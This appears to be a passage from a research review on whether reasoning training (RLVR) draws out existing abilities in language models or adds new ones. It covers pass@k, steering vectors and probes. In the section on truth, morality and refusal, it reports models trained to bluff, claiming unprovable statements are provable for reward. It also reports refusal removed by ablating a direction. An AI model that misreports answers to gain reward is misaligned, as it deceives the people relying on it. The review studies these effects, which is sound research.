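On MATH500, Karan and Du's method achieved 87% of the gain from RLVR, and lowering the temperature alone achieved two thirds of that gain. Comparing RLVR with a base model at ordinary settings can therefore overstate how much RLVR changes the model. Unlike RLVR, the method didn't reduce pass@k at large k, but it used about nine times as many tokens per answer. It also beat RLVR by a wide margin with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but the RLVR baseline there was poor, with a lower programming score than the model before RLVR.

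An even smaller intervention can bring a base model's accuracy to about the level of its RLVR-trained version. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's reply and let it write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B's reply had to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RLVR. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version. The researchers chose each opening by how well the sampled answers agreed with one another, so they didn't need to know the right answers.

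RLVR seems to produce much of its gain in the same way. In the researchers' own training runs, it raised the probability of the effective opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The base and trained models' predictions differed most for the first two tokens and were similar after that when both models were given the same text. The cue also made Olmo's answers longer, but length doesn't explain the gain, since some openings doubled answer length but scored worse than no cue.

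The cue works because of Olmo's training before RLVR. The last part of its pre-training data contained synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated this part of the training. Starting the reply with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. So the ability that RLVR brings out in Olmo came partly from earlier training to imitate reasoning traces. These results may not hold for a base model trained on little worked reasoning.

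### Twenty-nine problems

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured pass@k and also examined the model's activations. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, and saved 13 copies between the start and step 600. To compare the copies, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Autoencoders trained separately on each copy would learn different features, so the researchers trained one on all the copies together and kept it fixed.

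Du and colleagues found that only about ten features changed much, mostly in the last layers. The strengthened features respond to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Some of the weakened features respond to the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. They measured these changes at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed changes that appear only while the model writes.

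They then added the strengthened features to the base model's activations, without training it, and scored the answers in three ways.

| | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RLVR | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the abstract, this approach recovers around 80% of RLVR's gain, but in this experiment it recovered all of the gain. However, most of the gain came from the model learning to mark its final answer so that the grading script could find it. RLVR barely increased the number of right answers.

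When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy counting answers in any format reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The scores in this experiment and the previous one are consistent with a test of 120 problems, so the gain would be 13 problems. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of better reasoning, especially since the base model scored 0.275 in one experiment and 0.300 in the other.

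To test whether RLVR had made new problems solvable, they used another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They picked the 29 problems that the trained version got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

| Tries | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
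| Problems solved by the base model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

These 29 problems are a clear case of elicitation, because the base model solved every one at least once in 64 tries, and 23.5% of its answers were right. Comparing only one answer per problem would have credited RLVR with 29 new successes. The problems varied in difficulty, since the base model would have solved 88% of them within eight tries if each had a 23.5% chance per try, and it solved 78%. But few can have been very hard for it. A problem with only one right answer among the 64 has a 50% chance of being solved in 32 tries, and the base model solved 97% of the problems in that many, so at most two can have been that hard.

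This result doesn't conflict with the gain from longer training, because the two results come from different models. Du and colleagues don't report sampling the base model many times on the problems that the longer run newly solved, so some or all of that gain could also come from bringing out abilities the base model already had. "Genuine" here means only that the model found more right answers, rather than formatting them better.

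Putting worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect on easy problems. On GSM8K, examples raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly matching the 76.0% that the trained model scored without them. On the harder MATH-500, they raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. Formatting features don't explain all of the gain from training either. Removing a small set of arithmetic features from a trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features made almost no difference. Forcing the arithmetic features on in a base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RLVR.

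### Does one success in hundreds count?

Suppose a base model solves, within a few hundred tries, every problem that its trained version can solve. Concluding that RLVR adds no abilities would still require assuming that those successes are real solutions and that solving a problem so rarely counts as being able to solve it. Both assumptions are open to challenge.

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get the right answer to 23% of the problems within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024. Base models also give more varied answers than trained ones, which gives them more chances to hit the right number by accident. Luck could therefore account for some of the crossover at large k.

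Yue and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models had reached right answers by luck. They read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The crossover also appeared in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests, and on AIME24 after they removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess. They also raised the trained model's temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's, but it still fell behind at large k.

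Luck therefore can't account for the main result, but it is hard to separate from skill. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct counts the residents of a town who own four things. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805, also 100 too low. The method is sound, but the model reaches the right answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other.

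The second assumption is harder to defend. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may have guessed the answer. A correct solution this rare is also of little use without a way to pick it out from the 255 failures. Karan and Du's method and the two-token cues make rare successes frequent without checking any answers, which partly answers this objection. These results show that the base models had usable ability on many problems, but not on every problem that a model solves once in several hundred tries.

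Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, splits the gain from reinforcement learning into three parts instead of treating it as all new ability or all old. Finishing means answering before the token limit, and reliability means being right once finished. Reach counts the trained model's successes on problems that the base model got wrong in eight finished tries, minus the base model's successes on problems that the trained model got wrong in eight finished tries. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and half of those are right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and 60% of those are right, for a score of 54%. If reach is zero, Yang's method assigns 18 points of the gain to finishing and 6 to reliability.

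Yang compared 20 published RLVR models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models. The starting models had all already learned to write long reasoning, so the comparison isolates what RLVR adds after that. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. With enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach, meaning the ability to solve problems the starting model could not, added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In most cases, the starting model succeeded when given more tries, or the trained model's advantage vanished when it answered again, and the advantage held up on only 5 problems.

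In another test, Yang used language models as judges to identify the step that made a trained model's solution right and the base model's wrong. On the 28 problems where the difference wasn't just in the form or grading of the answer, the judges judged 26 steps decisive, and the base model had written every one of them in some other attempt. In 17 cases, even its wrong attempts contained the step but didn't carry it through. This fits the elicitation view closely. It also shows that bringing out an old ability can be a substantial improvement, as it is when a student learns to follow through on the right idea.

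### Longer training and outside help

RLVR may fail to expand what a model can solve simply because training is short and the problems give little signal. *ProRL*, a 2025 study that both Yang and Du and colleagues cite, reported that prolonged RLVR does expand it. A later model from the same line, ProRL v2, was trained for 3,000 steps. On Yang's physics problems, all of its gain at its training limit came from finishing sooner. It reliably solved three problems that its base model never solved, and the reverse never happened, but three problems are too few to support a conclusion. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps had almost no relation to reach.

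Under Yang's definition, a problem counts as unsolved only if the base model finished all eight tries and got each one wrong. If the definition also included problems that the base model never got right but sometimes failed to finish, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points. A higher token limit would probably reduce that figure.

According to *BroRL* (2025), ProRL v2 also stopped improving with more training steps alone, and eventually got worse. It improved again when trained with more sampled answers per problem, as we would expect if the rarity of correct answers had been holding it back. But its mathematics score rose only about a point above the old method's best result, and a higher average score doesn't show that the model can solve problems its base model never could.

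The clearest case of expanded abilities after longer training comes from competitive programming. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared three stages of one model. After fine-tuning on examples, and again after reinforcement learning on checking solutions, the model solved 57–59% of problems within 256 tries. After reinforcement learning on writing solutions, it solved 73%. The final stage also did best at every token budget, so longer answers alone don't explain the gap. The earlier stages might still catch up with thousands of tries, but the result contradicts the general claim that base models catch up within 256.

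Cai and colleagues expanded what models could solve by training them on a small number of solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 tries, fine-tuned it on the stronger model's solutions, and then ran GRPO on a wider set of problems. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The stronger model supplied the new approaches, so the method is best described as a small amount of distillation followed by RLVR that made those approaches reliable. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can add abilities that RLVR alone does not.

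### Combining skills

A model might also acquire an ability by combining skills it already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLVR teaches new skills this way. The researchers tested models on predicting the result of string transformations, an artificial task that let them control which skills a model had already learned. If a model can apply f and g separately but not one after the other, learning to compute f(g(x)) gives it a new ability.

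The most relevant test is in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, where the researchers knew everything in the pre-training data. They pre-trained a model on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The resulting model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more samples. This directly addresses the pass@k challenge, though in a small artificial setting.

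Other experiments have given conflicting results about what the model has to know before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that had learned two kinds of calculation. When its fine-tuning data included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those problems, reinforcement learning on the longer chains didn't help, even though the model could do each part. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs occasional correct answers to reinforce, and a model won't produce any if it never combines the parts.

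Results also depend on the choice of training problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills but struggled with problems that required both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on single skills didn't reliably carry over to combined tasks. Training on combined tasks improved performance on those tasks and usually preserved the single skills.

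When training does include combinations, models can go beyond the ones they practised. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems to 69%, compared with 40% after RLVR on ordinary problems. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models on chains of three operations and tested them on unfamiliar chains of two to eight. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised scores by about 40 points on average. These figures are for ordinary accuracy, so the starting models might still have solved the same problems with enough tries.

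In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) argue that pass@k misses part of what models learn. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers, using tree shapes not seen in training. Deep, lopsided trees remained harder than balanced ones.

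Elicitation and acquisition are hard to distinguish when a problem requires combining skills. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million tries, so 256 samples will almost certainly include no correct solution. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. This is a new ability if we measure whole problems, but only greater reliability at existing abilities if we measure individual steps.

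### From solving problems to holding views

The evidence suggests that most of the gains from short RLVR on small and medium-sized models come from bringing out abilities the base model already had, with exceptions in programming and combined skills. But solving a mathematics problem is different from holding a view. To conclude that RLVR leaves a model's beliefs unchanged, we would also have to assume that a response the base model gives occasionally already counts as its belief.

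That premise is much less plausible for opinions than for solutions. If a researcher asks a base model 256 times whether it is acceptable to lie to spare someone's feelings, the model will probably answer "yes" sometimes and "no" at other times. Under pass@k, it would count as holding both views. If training then raises the share of "yes" answers from 40% to 70%, the model's disposition has changed even though no new response has appeared. On Schwitzgebel's account of belief, a lasting change of that kind across many prompts is a change in the model's beliefs. The elicitation view of abilities is therefore compatible with large changes in opinion and does not support the overlay view.

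RLVR on mathematics pushes the model towards correct answers, whether or not the base model usually gave them. It doesn't score moral or political answers, so any change in them would be a side effect, and we can't predict the direction of that change from the results on problem-solving.

Showing that a base model could already produce a response settles little, because what matters to users is how the trained model responds by default. Refusals are an example. Wang and colleagues also tried different openings on requests that raise safety concerns. When the Olmo-3-7B base model had to start its reply with "I'm sorry", it tended to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. When it had to start with "Okay,", it refused less and gave more harmful answers, so the base model could already both refuse and comply.

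## What changes inside the network

A base model can often solve a problem or refuse a request before reasoning training makes it do so reliably. The answers alone can't show what the training changed, so some researchers compare a model's activations before and after training. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from such comparisons. Most of it concerns mathematics and logic puzzles, and very little examines how training changes the way a model processes truth, morality or refusal.

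### What a comparison of activations can show

Researchers often describe what a network represents as a direction in its activations, such as the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements. They compare the directions u and v from before and after training by their cosine,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a network with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

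Fitting a new probe to a model before and after training tests whether both versions contain the information in readable form, while reusing the old probe tests whether the information is still in the same place. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) fitted new probes to Qwen3-0.6B and to a version that someone else had trained with GRPO. The probes separated reasoning prompts from factual questions perfectly in both models (an AUROC of 1.00), but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only about 0.45. The task was easy, since a classifier that saw only the words of the prompts scored 0.99, but the result still shows that a new probe can score just as well after training even if the representation has moved a long way.

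Researchers test whether the model uses the information by adding a direction to its activations, as in the experiment on tool calls, and checking whether its behaviour changes. A direction used this way is called a steering vector.

If researchers don't know what to look for, they can train a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that a person can often recognise.

### Steering a base model through the steps of reasoning

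Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used both tools to test whether a base model could reason like its trained version if it were told when to take each kind of step. They studied nine pairs of models, and each base model had only been pre-trained. Of the trained models, four from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family had learned by reinforcement learning alone, four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B had been through both kinds of training.

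1. They looked for kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the trained model's activations over each sentence of its traces and trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features. Another language model then described what the sentences behind each feature had in common.
2. They built a steering vector in the base model for each kind of step. To do this, they ran the trained model's traces through the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. They adjusted the vectors until adding them made the base model more likely to predict what the trained model had predicted.
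3. They had the base model write solutions while the trained model read along. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activations determined the kind of step, and the software added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

Their measure of success is the share of the gap that steering closes:

gap recovered = (steered base − base) / (trained − base).

The table shows accuracy on MATH500, then the average gap recovered across MATH500, GSM8K and another set of competition problems.

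| Trained model | Training | Base | Steered base | Trained | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 68% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | −2% |
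| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | −3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 19% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 20% |

Steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning. For the distilled models, it recovered an average of 8% across all three tests. The abstract reports 11%, which matches the average for GSM8K and MATH500 alone.

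The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, has both a reinforcement-trained and a distilled version. Both versions reach about 97% on GSM8K. The base model reached 95.5% with vectors built for the reinforcement-trained version and 78.4% with vectors built for the distilled version. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches it new steps.

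The first half of that conclusion is weaker than the averages suggest. On the two harder tests, steering recovered only 49–60% of the gap for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, which leaves up to about half of their gains unexplained.

### Help from the trained model at every token

The main objection to this experiment is that the base model always has help from the trained model. The trained model reads every token, flags each disagreement and selects the kind of step, and its predictions also shaped the vectors. This is a lot of help, even though the trained model doesn't write the text itself.

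Venhoff and colleagues reply that they steered only about 5–12% of tokens for the reinforcement-trained models, too few to dictate answers. But 12% of a 500-token solution is 60 interventions, and far fewer well-placed hints could help a student avoid several mistakes.

Control experiments on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models show how much the hints matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. With a randomly chosen kind of step, it recovered only 20–28%. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the larger model and made the smaller one slightly worse than its base. Random vectors made both models worse. So the timing, which comes from the trained model, accounts for much of the success. This is consistent with the claim that timing is what the training teaches, but the trained model's disagreements may also indicate which steps are wrong.

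The objection is weaker against the comparison between the two kinds of training. The distilled models gave the same sort of help, were just as accurate at 32 billion parameters, and intervened about twice as often, yet their base models improved much less. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that this could also be because their method failed to find the right vectors for distilled models.

A better test would use the base model's own activations to determine when to steer. The methods from the last section that improved a base model through sampling or a two-token opening offer independent support, because they don't use a trained model while the base model generates text.

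### Old signals with new effects

Distilled models also reuse parts of their base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They compared the purely pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B with the version distilled from R1.

The researchers had GPT-4o mini mark where the distilled model backtracked in its traces, and ran the same text through the base model. They computed a steering vector from the base model's activations shortly before each of these points. Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. A vector computed from the distilled model itself had about the same effect, and the cosine between the two vectors was about 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

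So the signal existed before the training, and the training added the response to it. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' result for the same pair of models, where steering the base model recovered none of the gap. "The representation was already there" and "the training installed something" can therefore both be true. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models and one direction, however. They also found that backtracking and the direction can each occur without the other, so this is only part of the mechanism.

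Another way to compare two models is to give both the same text. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles about stacking blocks. In some versions, they replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, so that "pick up" might become "attack". QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the puzzles in one renamed version. Qwen2.5-32B solved 21% of the ordinary puzzles and none in that renamed version.

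As QwQ reasoned, its representation of each renamed action came to reflect the action's role in the puzzle, regardless of the word used for it. When the researchers took representations from late in successful traces and added them early in new traces, QwQ's accuracy improved, so the representations weren't just a by-product. But the base model's representations changed in much the same way when it read QwQ's traces, though slightly more slowly. The base model could build the right representations from this kind of text, but it didn't write such text itself.

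Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, reached a similar conclusion, that post-training did little to change what a model had worked out before it started to write. They studied seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, including purely pre-trained, instruction-following, distilled and reinforcement-trained ones, and trained probes to predict the correct answer from the activations at that point. On logic puzzles, the best later version beat the base model by at most 5 points on the probe measure, but by 11 to 33 points in the answers it gave. On mathematics, the differences were 11 to 12 points for the probe and 49 to 54 for the answers.

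Probe accuracy rose as the models reasoned, and also when the base model read traces by DeepSeek-R1. In a similar test on the instruction-following version, rows of dots and traces about other problems didn't raise accuracy, so the content of the text mattered. Part of the rise may be trivial, though, if the trace had already stated its conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues included one test of factual accuracy, HaluEval, which needs little reasoning. The probe's accuracy on it stayed roughly level during the trace. The best later version beat the base model by only 2–4 points on probe accuracy, compared with 11–32 points on answer accuracy. This is some evidence that training improved how the models reported facts more than how well they recognised them. But the base model's probe was right only about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so it was a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

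### Thirteen versions of one small model

Comparing a base model with a finished one leaves out the stages of training in between. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a version of OLMo-2-1B that already followed instructions as it went through RLVR. They used 13 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, from step 200 to step 2,600.

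Researchers took solutions to school arithmetic problems that the model had got right and planted a mistake in an early step, for instance by adding 3 to a number. They trained probes to detect the mistake from the activations at a later step that depended on it. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, and the variation was smaller than the margin of error. Two other kinds of planted mistake also gave flat results.

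To check that their method could detect a change, Bangera and Gupta trained probes to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones using solutions without mistakes. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but were close to chance at the intermediate steps. The near-chance result also suggests that the representation of mistakes did not move far during training, a concern raised by Nabi's result. Because Bangera and Gupta fitted new probes for mistakes at each checkpoint, such a move might not have affected those probes' scores, but it should have made the checkpoints distinguishable at the intermediate steps.

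The title is still too strong. The model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement for any internal change to explain. The first checkpoint came 200 steps into training, but in the fixed-autoencoder study from the last section, most of the change in features happened in the first 50 steps. A similar early change in OLMo-2-1B would have ended before Bangera and Gupta's first measurement. Their probes also can't show whether the model became better at acting on a mistake it had always represented.

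### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same problems

The models that Venhoff and colleagues compared differed in both their training problems and their training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in problems by training three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a purely pre-trained model, on the same mathematics problems. One learned by GRPO. The other two imitated correct answers by Qwen3-32B, one with its thinking traces and one without.

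The table shows how far training moved the activations, alongside average accuracy. For each layer, the distance is between the activations' average positions before and after training, using only the two directions in which the activations varied most. These distances have no natural unit.

| Version | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, non-reasoning |
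|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | – | 27.7% | 45.7% |
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Imitation with traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| Imitation without traces | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 32.3% | 29.0% |

On mathematics, GRPO improved accuracy most and changed the activations least. It also changed the model's word choices less than imitation without traces did. Huan and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. The divergence was 0.084 for GRPO and 0.372 for imitation without traces on MATH500, and 0.019 and 0.283 on an instruction-following test. This fits the idea that a model trained on its own text stays closer to its starting point.

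Huan and colleagues also suggest that the larger internal shift explains why the imitating models lost general abilities. Their figures don't support this well. On the non-reasoning tests, GRPO and imitation with traces moved the activations almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2), yet the GRPO model gained 7.5 points and the model trained on traces lost 24.6. Some of that loss may not be lost knowledge. The model trained on traces probably wasn't answering HaluEval questions in the required form, since it scored 2.3% on a test where guessing should get about half the questions right.

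Reinforcement learning does not always leave activations nearly unchanged, since the model Nabi examined had also been trained with GRPO. Huan and colleagues' result is good evidence, but only for one base model and one set of problems.

### How the internal state moves over a trace

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (July 2026), Harrasse, Lan and colleagues used a different kind of comparison, which seemed to support the opposite conclusion. They argue that reasoning training reorganises how a model's internal state develops over a whole trace.

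They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and compressed them into a short list of numbers, z. They then assumed that the model is always in one of a few hidden states, and that the current state s determines how z changes from one sentence to the next:

z at the next sentence = A_s · z + b_s + noise.

The researchers estimated the matrix A_s and the vector b_s for each state, and the probability of switching from each state to every other. They compared three purely pre-trained models with versions distilled from R1, and compared Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B.

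| Model | States in effective use, base | States in effective use, trained | Chance of staying in a state, base | Chance of staying in a state, trained | Departure from random switching, base | Departure from random switching, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 | 5.30 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Llama 8B | 4.60 | 4.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 | 5.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
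| Qwen 32B and QwQ | 5.25 | 5.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Switching between states was less random in all four trained models. The word "persistent" in the title is harder to justify, because the chance of staying in a state clearly rose only for Llama. The overall difference remained when Harrasse and colleagues looked only at problems that both models had solved, and the pattern broke down when they shuffled the sentences. They also shifted base models' activations towards the trained models' switching patterns, and the base models then solved some problems they had consistently failed.

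This result conflicts less with the others than it appears. Harrasse and colleagues compared models that were each reading their own text, and a trained model's trace is more orderly, moving from setting up a problem to working on it and checking it. When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave both models the same text, the internal difference mostly disappeared. A trained model could therefore take a very different path through its internal states even if training had hardly changed how it processes any given text. None of the controls just described rules this out, because none gives both models the same trace. If a base model showed the same pattern of switching when reading the trained model's traces, the reorganisation would lie mainly in the text.

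The new path would still matter, because a model has to produce the text before it can benefit from reading it, and training changed the weights that produce the text. But the path would not require a new way of representing the problem.

The studies also examined models trained in different ways. The evidence that little changes inside the network comes mostly from models trained by reinforcement learning alone, such as OLMo-2-1B and the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, but Harrasse and colleagues' comparison included no such models. Distillation seems to change more, judging by the shifts Huan and colleagues found on mathematics and by how little steering recovered for distilled models.

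### Truth, morality and refusal

Few studies track truth, values or refusal through reasoning training, and each of the closest ones differs from the ideal experiment.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, followed a representation of truth through RLVR that rewarded bluffing. A 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. A claim that it followed earned a payment b even without proof. The opposite claim earned r, but only if the model backed it with a complete list of everything that did follow. If the model produces a valid list with probability p, honesty on a statement that doesn't follow pays better on average when

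p · r > b.

The model began with p = 0.77, so r had to be about 1.3 times b. When r was somewhat lower than that, training usually taught the model to call nearly everything provable.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe for the right answer before the training and kept it fixed. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still ranked provable statements above unprovable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. They conclude that the models still represented the truth but had stopped reporting it.

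But AUROC measures only the ranking. When the researchers also kept the probe's original cutoff, the probe classified 55–98% of the unprovable statements as provable, matching the models' new answers. In models that stayed honest or recovered, the old cutoff still worked. The bluffing models' activations still distinguished the two kinds of statement, but those for many unprovable statements had moved to the "provable" side of the cutoff, so the models hadn't simply kept their old internal verdict while saying something else. It is hard to tell without steering the models whether this shift counts as a changed belief or as preparation for a false answer. The models also gave their verdict before the supporting list, so they weren't learning to reason before answering.

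The best evidence on morality and refusal comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which tracks OLMo-3-7B from pre-training to its final instruction-following version. The study used three collections of stories and scenarios to compute directions that separate moral from neutral text. These directions had settled by the end of pre-training. Fine-tuning on examples then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with the originals. The cosine stayed there after preference training and remained between 0.757 and 0.759 throughout reinforcement learning.

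This suggests that reinforcement learning barely changed how the model represents moral content. The model's moral verdicts could still have changed, because a direction that separates moral text from neutral text can mark lying as a moral subject without distinguishing acceptable lies from unacceptable ones.

The refusal direction, by contrast, is largely a product of post-training, since its cosine similarity with its counterpart in the base model is only 0.155. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the final direction, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while performance on moral judgements barely changed (73% against 75%). A model can therefore lose its tendency to refuse without losing its ability to judge right and wrong. But comparing the base model with the final version doesn't show which stage of post-training built the refusal direction.

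Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found much the same division in an older study, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared pre-trained Llama and Mistral models with their instruction-following versions, none of which had learned to write long reasoning traces. To find where a model stores a fact, they copied activations from a true statement into a false one, one location at a time, and noted where this changed the model's verdict to "true". For the Llama models, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or more. The direction for truth also stayed similar, while the direction for refusal changed. It is reasonable to guess that reasoning training works like the rest of post-training and so disturbs refusals more than facts, but these experiments don't test that.

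### The argument from unchanged representations

One could use these results to make a simple argument for the overlay view. If a model represents truth, moral content or its own mistakes the same way after training as before, then training has changed its writing but not its beliefs.

The argument fails because a model can start to use an old representation differently. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) gives an example from preference training, in which a model was taught to answer from a supplied document when the document contradicted what it had learned earlier. The share of such answers rose from 58% to 96%, while the direction associated with this choice kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 with the original. A researcher who looked only at the direction would have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

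Ward and colleagues' backtracking signal shows the same thing in a reasoning model, since it barely affected the base model but changed the distilled model's behaviour. The argument therefore fails on Schwitzgebel's behavioural account of belief. It does little better on Herrmann and Levinstein's account, which includes a condition of use, so a change in how the model uses a representation is relevant to whether it counts as a belief.

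It is also unsafe to infer a change in belief from a rotated direction, because training can rotate a direction by rearranging the network around it. This may have happened when fine-tuning rotated OLMo-3's moral directions by 40 degrees. Probes still recognised moral content perfectly afterwards, and the rotation alone doesn't show that any verdict changed.

To show that reasoning training did not change a model's moral views, a researcher would need to fit a probe for verdicts before the training and keep it fixed. Both the probe's ranking and its cutoff would have to work after training, and steering along its direction would have to change the trained model's verdicts as it changed the base model's. Bottman and Oblomkov came closest. They fixed their probe in advance and checked the cutoff, but they tested for truth on one artificial task and didn't steer.

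## Habits that reasoning training leaves behind

Problems in mathematics and programming don't teach a model whether to help a thief, admit ignorance or agree with a user. If a model's behaviour in those situations changes after training on such problems, that would be evidence against the overlay view. Nearly all the experiments below are training comparisons, but the models compared often differ in more than their reasoning training.

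### Refusals lost after training on mathematics

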